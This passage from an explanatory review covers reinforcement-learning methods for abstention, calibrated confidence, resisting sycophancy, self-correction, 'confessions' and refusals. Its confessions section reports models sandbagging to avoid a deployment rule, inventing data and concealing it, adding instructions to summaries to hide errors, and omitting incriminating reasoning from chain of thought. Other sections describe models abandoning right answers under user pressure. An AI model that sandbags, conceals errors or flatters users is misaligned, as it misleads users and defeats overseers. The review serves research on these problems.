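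Two Qwen3 models were then trained with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. After training, when the 8-billion-parameter model failed to give a right answer, it still gave a wrong one instead of abstaining 99% of the time. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 lowered this only to 98%.

Their remedy, *hindsight refusal augmentation*, adds abstentions rather than refusals, despite its name. It copies each failed attempt up to the final answer and replaces that answer with "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem. Here is how far I got:". The model then writes a short summary of what it tried. The copy gets a reward of 0 and joins the training batch alongside the original attempt, which keeps its reward of −1.

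If all eight replies in a group are wrong, the model normally learns nothing from them. Adding eight abstaining copies makes the mean reward −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so each copy has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If six of the original eight replies are right, the method adds only two copies, each with an advantage of −0.5. The copies have a positive advantage only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which keeps the threshold for answering at 50%.

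| Training on Countdown | 8 billion: right | Failures that were wrong answers | 14 billion: right | Failures that were wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66% | 63.3% | 79% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 62.7% | 99% | 68.2% | 23% |
| The same, with hindsight copies | 61.0% | 7% | 67.3% | 1% |
| Supervised, on right answers and abstentions | 59.1% | 17% | 63.1% | 15% |

The copies clearly helped, but a shortage of abstentions can't fully explain why the 8-billion-parameter model failed without them. In this comparison, it abstained on 13.9% of problems before training, often enough for most groups of 16 to include an abstention. The larger model abstained less often before training (7.9%) and still learned from the rewards alone.

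Guan and colleagues also tested the models on Sudoku, which was not part of the models' training. The supervised models solved none of the puzzles and abstained on more than 90%. When trained with hindsight copies, the smaller model solved 46.3%, about as many as before training. Wrong answers fell from 89% to 43% of its failures. The larger model solved 44.9%, down from 50.8%.

The more common remedy is a supervised warm-up, which Jha and colleagues used. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) measured its effect on questions that can't be answered as asked, such as finding x² + y when y is undefined. They wanted a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to abstain and say what was missing. The warm-up used 4,600 examples written by a larger model.

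| Training | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Also explained correctly what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Warm-up only | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Reinforcement learning could make abstentions more frequent because the model already produced some. It had much less effect on correct explanations, which the model had almost never given before training.

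Earlier training can also remove a behaviour that a later reward is supposed to strengthen. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B first with a reward for right answers only and then with one that favoured abstaining on questions it couldn't answer. The model stopped abstaining altogether in the first stage and never started again in the second.

### When the model stops answering

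Gao and colleagues saw the opposite failure when they trained the same model from the start with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, using questions from Natural Questions. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All its rewards were then equal, so training had no further effect. They call this the "abstention trap" and attribute it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were common early in training and always push the model towards abstaining.

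Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically how this can happen even when the best policy would answer many questions. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. The answer threshold is then λ/(1 + λ), or 82% if λ is 4.5. Suppose the model answers a question with probability σ(v), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model and v is a number the model computes for that question. If its answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is σ(v)m, where

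$$m = p - \lambda(1-p)$$

is the average reward for answering. The optimiser changes v in proportion to the slope of this reward, which is σ′(v)m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). The KL penalty pulls v back towards its starting value v₀, and its slope contains the same factor. The total push on v is

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big].$$

The factor σ′(v) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, 0.0099 when it answers 1% of the time and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The term in brackets grows as the model drifts further from its starting point, but much more slowly than σ′(v) shrinks. Between answer rates of 1% and 0.01%, v goes from −4.6 to −9.2, while σ′(v) falls by 99%. The reward's push and the KL penalty's pull therefore both weaken as abstention becomes nearly certain.

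The total KL penalty for always abstaining is also limited. For a model that started out answering 88% of the time, it is 2.12β, or about 0.02 points when β is 0.01. If the divergence were averaged over the frozen copy's replies instead, which RLHF doesn't normally do, it would grow without limit as the model came closer to always abstaining, and this would keep the model answering some questions.

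Fading alone wouldn't make a model abstain on everything. If every question had its own independent v, questions worth answering would have a positive m and their v would rise. Che and colleagues show that, in their model, a collapse needs three conditions:

- answering every question loses points on average;
- the questions share a limited internal signal, so a change that makes the model answer one question less often also affects others;
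- abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

The first condition is common on hard factual tests. When AA-Omniscience launched in 2025 with a penalty of 1, only three of more than 36 models scored above zero. A developer can avoid the condition in training by choosing easier questions.

Che and colleagues deliberately created it. In their training set, 80% of the questions were hard ones that the model got right 15–35% of the time, and 20% were easy ones that it got right at least 90% of the time. Suppose the rates are 25% and 95%, and a wrong answer loses 4.5 points. Answering a hard question then loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725. These are the average rewards for three policies:

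| Policy | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | −2.36 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 20% | 0.145 |
| Abstain on everything | 0% | 0 |

The hard questions dominate the early updates, and because the signal is shared, these updates also make the model answer fewer easy questions. As the model answers less, its average reward climbs from −2.36 towards 0, which looks like successful training. The reward it is still missing, 0.145, is small by comparison. A developer who also tracked coverage on easy questions would notice the problem.

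Che and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models short factual questions and required the first token of each reply to be one of two symbols, for answering or abstaining. They also tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. In all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering these fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten updates. The model had not lost the knowledge, since it still got 94–97% of them right when forced to answer. The training algorithm compared each reply with the average of the others in its group but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division couldn't have caused the drop.

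To check the cause, they repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at almost 100%. At the end of the original runs, the measured push from the reward was zero and the pull from the KL penalty was nearly zero.

The 7-billion-parameter model had only one run. It also collapsed within ten updates and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 before recovering. By the end, its median probability of answering an easy question was back to 100%, but the mean was only 65%, so it still abstained on many of them. The theory predicts this late recovery because the model slowly gets better at separating easy questions from hard ones. Few developers would continue a collapsed run for thousands of updates in the hope that it would recover.

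### How GRPO can erase the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a separate problem, which changes the threshold that the model learns. Consider a group of eight replies with seven abstentions and one wrong answer:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the wrong answer | Advantage of each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.331 | −2.65 | 0.38 |
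| 4.5 | −0.563 | 1.488 | −2.65 | 0.38 |

The division cancels the size of the penalty, as it did with TruthRL's abstention rewards, so the wrong answer's advantage is always −√7. If the one answer is right, its advantage is √7. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average is

$$p\sqrt{7} - (1-p)\sqrt{7} = (2p - 1)\sqrt{7},$$

which is positive whenever p is above one half. The developer who set the penalty at 4.5 wanted a threshold of 82%, but these groups teach the model to answer at anything above 50%.

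This happens when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. When answers are more common, the size of the penalty affects the result again. For example, if the model gets a question right 70% of the time and the penalty is 4.5, it should abstain. GRPO pushes it towards abstaining while answers are common, but back towards answering once they become rare. The model ends up still guessing occasionally, at a rate that depends more on the group size than on the penalty.

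Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a small decision layer on signals taken from a language model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 moved the layer by the same amount. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the penalty matter again. The wrong answer in the table would then have an advantage of −0.875 or −3.94, depending on the penalty. The paper by He and colleagues also leaves out the division, but the Qwen2.5 models still collapsed without it.

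Discarding groups in which every reply earns the same reward, a common way to speed up training, doesn't prevent one either. If a model answers 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of its groups of eight contain only abstentions. Replacing those groups makes each update more informative but requires correspondingly more samples. Che and colleagues prove that the reward's average effect on the model, per sampled reply, stays the same.

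### Training confidence and applying the threshold later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the system withholds answers below the threshold only when people use it. In the notation used for RLCR, with an added weight α on right answers, the reward is

$$R = \alpha c - (q - c)^2.$$

RLCR sets α to 1, whereas Che and colleagues argue for a value above 1 and use 2. If the model answers correctly with probability p and honestly reports p as its confidence, its average reward is (α − 1)p + p². With α at 1, this curve is flat at p = 0, so a small improvement on a question the model almost always gets wrong barely raises the reward. With α at 2, the slope there is 1, so the reward rises by about as much as p does.

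The average reward changes with the reported confidence q at a rate of 2(p − q), where p is the probability that the answer is right. The rate is therefore largest in magnitude when q is furthest from p. If the model reports 0% for an answer that is right 90% of the time, the rate is 1.8, and no factor comparable to σ′(v) shrinks it. Such a factor returns if the model writes its confidence as sampled text, but the researchers expect this to do little harm because language models usually start out overconfident.

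In simulations with a good internal signal, where the best policy would answer 46.9% of questions, the version with abstention as an action ended up answering none. The version with reported confidence answered 44.2%. The language-model results point the same way:

| Qwen2.5 model | Coverage at an 82% threshold | Accuracy | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
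| 1.5 billion, after (three runs) | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7 billion, after (one run) | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

This is good evidence that training confidence avoids a collapse, but weaker evidence that the confidence was useful. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same questions, the reported confidence did no better than always reporting the average accuracy, which would give a Brier penalty of 0.21 for the trained smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one. The confidence also came from a small added layer that read the model's internal state, so the experiment didn't test confidence expressed in words. In practice, the design is close to the selectors that Terven and colleagues trained.

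### Changing the reward or the advantage

Other remedies from 2026 keep abstention as an action and change a different step. Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, sets the reward according to whether any reply in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers earn 1 and everything else, including an abstention, earns −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. The group provides a current test of whether the model can answer, unlike the labels in R-Tuning, which stay fixed as the model changes.

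This rule favours answering even when the model is unlikely to be right. If the other seven replies in a group of eight all attempt the question, an answer earns more on average than an abstention when p, the chance that it is correct, exceeds (1 − p)⁷, which is true above about 20%. With groups of 16, the threshold drops to 13%. The rule has no penalty that a developer could raise to make the model more cautious.

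KARL also changes the order of training. In the first stage, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, so groups of wrong answers and abstentions have no effect. The other half use the new reward, which keeps some abstentions alive. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
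|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Models gave more right answers with KARL than with the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. For Llama, this was worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is no more than 1.5 times the credit for a right one. Qwen gave 14 more right answers per hundred questions and 19 more wrong ones, so it would score lower with KARL if the penalty and credit were equal. The clearest gain was on biomedical questions from outside the training data, where Llama gave 19 more right answers per hundred and 6 more wrong ones.

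Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the rewards at 1, 0 and −1 and adjust the advantage of each abstention after GRPO has calculated it. They add 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the replies that attempted the question. Each abstention's advantage rises by 1 if every attempt fails and falls by 1 if every attempt succeeds. They adjust the advantage because an earlier version, which changed the reward itself, lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points. Changing the reward altered the group's mean and standard deviation, so training reinforced rare correct answers to hard questions less strongly.

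The adjustment changes sign at 50%, so it doesn't give the developer a new threshold. It also strengthens the push towards abstaining in groups where every attempt is wrong, which Gao and colleagues blame for the abstention trap. Any benefit was small. With one run of 20 updates per method, Llama's abstention score improved on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench. When Pan and colleagues multiplied the adjustment by 0.3 or 0.5, the 0.3 version did much worse than both the 0.5 version and the unadjusted method, which suggests that chance differences between runs were larger than the gain.

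Liang and colleagues use labels that show whether each question has an answer. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. On unanswerable ones, an abstention earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if a second model judges that it explains correctly what is missing. The penalty for needless abstention mattered a good deal:

| Reward for abstaining on an answerable question | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
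|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

This approach suits questions with missing information, because a labeller can see that y is undefined. It would be a poor way to teach a model the limits of its own knowledge. A question about when the Suez Canal opened is answerable, so a model that doesn't know the date would get −1 for saying so and 0 for inventing one.

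### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL also treats abstention as an action, yet the models Wei and colleagues trained with it kept answering. Che and colleagues offer some reasons. TruthRL's penalty is 1, which already puts the threshold at 50%, so GRPO's normalisation has no larger penalty to erase. Its training questions may also have been easy enough that a model could answer all of them without losing points overall. This is plausible where the model could consult retrieved documents, since Llama then got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong before training. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama to answer from memory, it started with more wrong answers than right ones, and one of their settings did produce a collapse.

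They also warn that a rising average reward can hide a collapse, but Wei and colleagues measured abstention directly. When given documents, their trained Llama model abstained on 24.0% of all CRAG questions and on 84.5% of a subset that almost no method could answer. The model could evidently treat easy and hard questions differently, which a shared signal would have made difficult. Losing points on average doesn't always lead to a collapse. In the KARL comparison, Llama's final run with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 still answered 46% of Natural Questions.

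The proofs by Che and colleagues apply to simplified models of the decision to answer, with only a few adjustable numbers, and leave out common features of GRPO such as clipping. They also don't cover networks that both decide whether to answer and write the answer, as ordinary language models do. The experiments used two such networks, but both were fairly small and from the same family, and the question mix was designed to cause the problem. The experiments also gave the models a special symbol for abstaining. A model that says "I don't know" in its own words makes that choice over several tokens, and the researchers haven't tested whether it would collapse in the same way.

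## Admitting error without giving way when right

The rewards described so far apply to a model's first answer. If the user then objects, the model has to decide whether to withdraw that answer. For example, a user who has been told when the Suez Canal opened might reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

| | First answer was 1869 (right) | First answer was 1859 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
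| Model holds | Keeps a right answer | Repeats a mistake |
| Model concedes | Drops a right answer | Withdraws a mistake |

A rater who can check the date will reward the model for keeping the correct answer, 1869, and for withdrawing the wrong one, 1859. But a rater who can't check it and likes models to be agreeable will reward conceding in both cases. Training on this second kind of rating produces *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

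Even a small reward for agreement moves the boundary. Suppose a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the rater adds a bonus b whenever the model concedes and gives a different answer. Let p be the probability that the first answer is right, and s the model's chance of finding the right answer if the first was wrong. Holding earns p on average and conceding earns (1 − p)s + b, so holding pays when

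$$p > \frac{s+b}{1+s}.$$

If s is 0.5 and there is no bonus, the model should hold whenever p is above 33%. A bonus of 0.3 raises the threshold to 53%, and a bonus of 1 raises it to 100%.

The objection should also lower p, because people object more often to wrong answers. If users challenge 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a model that was 60% sure of 1869 should be only 20% sure after a challenge. Most experimenters challenge every answer, so in their experiments a challenge is not evidence of an error, and a model that sensibly defers to real users may look too compliant.

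### What preference data favour

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta with the challenge quoted above. The assistants sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one, even after stating high confidence in the right one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, though such an admission doesn't always come with a new answer. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

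To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those features. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, but raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

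On a test of 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply, which endorsed the misconception, above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Because each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, the 95% figure probably overstates the bias in ordinary use. Some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that training began.

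Agreement is often the right response, which this analysis did not take into account. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the cases by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

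| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters in two of the datasets thus rewarded agreement mainly when it was warranted, while Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded it most when the claim was invalid. Even rewarding warranted agreement can teach a reward model to score all agreement highly if the model can't tell valid claims from invalid ones.

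Automated judges can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using grading instructions that either stressed or suppressed these values. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points. Without any extra training, placing a user profile just before the question raised it more, by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models.

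### How newer models respond to a challenge

Recent studies disagree about whether challenging a model's answer without giving a reason does more harm than good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model switched to a wrong answer on 42–43% of the questions they had got right, and corrected only 12.5–14% of their wrong answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that such challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones.

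*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) traced much of the harm to short replies. Models answered four-option exam questions, received the same challenge Sharma and colleagues used, and could write up to a set number of tokens before giving a final answer.

| Model | Reply limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
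| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

If a model starts with accuracy a, drops a share k of its right answers and repairs a share c of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak. A challenge therefore helps only when

$$a < \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, a challenge raises accuracy if the model starts below 76%, and it started at 66%. A model that dropped right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates, but started at 90%, would lose about 8 points. The two models that dropped over 40% of their right answers would gain from a challenge only if they started below about 25%.

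Larger models vary widely in how often they give way when challenged. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) put 32,270 challenges to models that answer questions about images. False assertions raised the rate of giving way by 6 to 73 percentage points over a control. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way least but accepted the fewest corrections, while Grok 4.6 gave way about as rarely and accepted many more. A test that measured only how often models give way would rate the two about equally. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 dropped 20% of its right answers after "Are you sure?", but the test covered only 20 cases, so the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%.

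Models find it harder to resist a wrong suggestion when it comes with reasons. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested three ways of adding a wrong suggestion to probability problems. The most disruptive cut performance by an average of 34%, and the others by 11% and 7%. Some of the strongest models were highly vulnerable to misleading justifications written by another model, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

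Results also depend on how researchers count a model that withdraws its answer without offering another. A model that changes its answer from "1869" to "I don't know" has abstained, which may be reasonable if it was unsure to begin with. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that counting such withdrawals as the same failure as switching to a wrong answer can reverse a comparison.

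### Training on one case and on both

Developers can build preference pairs that favour sticking to a right answer, but those pairs may teach the model to stick to every answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The user responded to a right answer by suggesting a wrong one and asking whether the model was sure. If the model's answer was wrong, it received a reference note with evidence for the right one.

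DPO training on the pressure cases alone led models to drop fewer right answers in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model also became worse at accepting evidence. The largest loss came on a fact-checking dataset, where Llama 3.1 8B dropped right answers 33 points less often but also corrected wrong ones 54 points less often when given the note.

Training on both kinds of case together improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations, but not in the other seven. On questions about obscure people and things, the same Llama model abandoned right answers 47 points less often and accepted evidence 13.5 points more often. Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave way before training, improved on both behaviours in only one dataset. So preference pairs can teach a model when to keep its answer and when to change it, though not reliably, if they cover both kinds of case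 and their labels come from an answer key.

Lee found a similar link when altering a model's internal activations directly. A change that stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning any right answers also reduced the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer immediately in those tests, and a further experiment suggested that the two behaviours share an internal signal only when the model cannot reason before answering.

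### Rewarding improvement between two attempts

A model can also look for its own mistakes without any evidence from a user. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to do this with a method called SCoRe. The model solves a problem, is told that its solution might contain an error, and tries again. It gets the same message whether or not the solution was right. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on its first attempt and only 41.4% on its second.

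The researchers first tried supervised training on recorded corrections. One version used the model's own successful repairs, and another, Pair-SFT, matched wrong solutions with right ones to the same problem. Neither raised accuracy by more than 1.8 points between attempts, for two reasons:

- The recordings contain the original model's mistakes, and a model makes different ones after training. As training went on, the model got better at repairing the recorded mistakes but worse at repairing its own.
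- The models learned to change very little. When the researchers added examples in which both attempts were right, to discourage needless changes, the Pair-SFT model stopped turning any wrong answers into right ones.

Reinforcement learning lets the model practise on its current mistakes, but by itself it doesn't stop the model from repeating its first answer. On the training problems, solving the problem at once and then copying the solution can earn as much reward as learning to correct mistakes.

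SCoRe makes copying less attractive in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps first attempts close to the original model's. The model then has to improve on its first attempt to earn more. In the second stage, both attempts earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also earns a bonus of

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts. With α set to 2 for illustration, the four cases earn:

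| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Under these totals, the model could earn more by making a deliberate mistake and then correcting it than by answering correctly both times. It showed no sign of doing this, since its first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

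These are the results on the mathematics problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In mathematics, the untrained model lost 11.2 points between attempts, while the model trained with SCoRe gained 4.4. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, so SCoRe mainly taught the model to keep its right answers. In programming, corrections mattered more. They rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems, and the gain between attempts rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points. Without the bonus, the gain in mathematics fell from 4.4 to 2.6 points, and without the first stage it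 fell to 2.2.

SCoRe needs problems with checkable answers, and Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction. Nobody in the experiments argued for a wrong answer, so the results don't show how the model would respond to a mistaken user. Reasoning models now do much of their correcting before the user sees an answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches the company's models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes as they think.

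### Confessions

A model may ignore an instruction, cheat on a test or make up data. These faults are harder for a checker to find than a wrong answer, and admitting them in the answer would usually lower its score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the admission separately.

After answering, the model is prompted by a system message to write a report, called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

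In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences but got the lengths wrong. It then reported in its confession that it had not complied.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model broke the rules in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 22% of its violations.

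A model that confessed to everything would never fail to admit misbehaviour, so false confessions matter too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that when the model had not misbehaved in the way being tested, it mostly denied doing so or didn't mention it, both before and after training. In *Did you lie?* (2026), however, Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

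When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report this as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Either more careful checking or greater honesty could explain the change. Reports got worse on one test, which measured *sandbagging*, or doing badly on purpose. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it gave them to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

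Almost all the misses OpenAI examined came from unclear instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. A model that firmly but wrongly believes the canal opened in 1859 can honestly report that it answered correctly. Neither a confession nor an honest statement of confidence can help with such errors. A confession also doesn't correct the answer, so a user given the wrong date is no better off unless someone passes the report on.

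OpenAI called the method a proof of concept and did not report using it in a released model in either of its two posts. Related work suggests that the skill can spread beyond the training task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives.

### Whether an honest report is easier to reward than an honest answer

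A confession judge can be fooled, just as an answer judge can, so separating the rewards isn't enough to make the report honest. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is still the easiest way for the report to score well. On a hard programming task, a real solution might pass 10% of the time and a trick that fools the grader 50% of the time, so the model earns more reward by using the trick. In the report, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can show exactly how, and if the judge accepts more than half of such admissions, admitting earns more reward than denying.

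One test used the word-count task and a judge that was bad at counting. As training went on, the judge accepted the model's wrong answers more often. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence that a weak judge can train a model to admit faults that are easy to verify once pointed out, such as a miscounted sentence.

The argument is weaker for subtle faults. Suppose the judge would notice that a fault had been left out 1% of the time, but would misunderstand and reject a true admission 5% of the time. If the penalties are equal, the model does better to leave the fault out and perhaps confess to something minor. A developer could penalise an omission more than five times as heavily as a rejected admission, or give the judge more time to investigate. But if the judge never notices the omission, no penalty can deter it,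 and honest reports are as hard to reward as honest answers on subjects where raters can't find the errors.

A confession can also miss faults that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using confessions alongside the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. In many of their tests, a monitor that used confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. But the chain of thought may become less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and concluded that developers need other ways to audit models.

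Answers and confessions have separate rewards, but both rewards change the same network, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter doesn't change that answer. Training on answers could still affect the reporter.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents, including cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *"Not solved"*. Two of them bear on confessions, according to 李 in *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. One model couldn't find the data it needed, invented plausible historical values and concealed this until someone asked directly. This suggests that routinely asking a model for a report can uncover what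 its answer leaves out. Another model added instructions to its own summaries to hide errors from the user. If it could see such a summary when it later wrote a confession, it might hide errors there too.

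## Declining unsafe requests, wholly or in part

Refusals, unlike hedges and admissions of error, follow a written policy, so a labeller or another model can check each reply against it. The policy has to be detailed enough to settle hard cases, and training has to reward replies that comply with it.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI approached unsafe requests in the GPT-4 period. The approach starts from two documents, a *content policy* that sorts requests into categories and a *behaviour policy* that sets the right kind of reply for each. For example, the model should refuse a request to write hateful text but carry out a request to classify it, because the two requests fall into different categories.

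### When raters have to guess

Raters without detailed instructions rely on their own judgement. In one OpenAI experiment, some raters ranking replies to messages about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

Even experienced labellers can produce a skewed dataset. Mu and colleagues gave theirs detailed scoring guidelines and asked for varied replies to each request, but didn't specify how many of the harmless requests should include a low-ranked refusal. Only a third had one. High-ranked refusals outnumbered low-ranked ones by three to one, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost the same as helpful answers. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the language model trained with that reward model refused every harmless request in the test set. The researchers fixed the data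 by making sure every harmless request had a low-ranked refusal.

Mu and colleagues mention a judgemental tone in refusals as a typical result of vague instructions to raters, and the problem persists in newer models. When the models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) declined a request, they gave an ethical reason 70% of the time and cited a policy only 6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of cases, while GPT-4o mostly refused without giving a reason. The study did not trace these patterns to the raters.

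Training a model on which replies users like would not teach it the policy either. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people requests to put to a chatbot, asked them to imagine an innocent or a malicious motive for each, and had them rate the replies. The best-received way of declining was partial compliance, meaning general information without usable detail, which drew less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. But participants liked full compliance best of all, even when the motive they imagined was malicious. Six automated judges, five of them reward models, often ranked partial compliance last, so training on their scores would also move the model's refusals away from the policy.

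### Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues' method replaces the rater's overall impression with a list of small questions that a language model can answer. The behaviour policy allows three types of response:

| Response type | Example of a request | Ideal reply |
|---|---|---|
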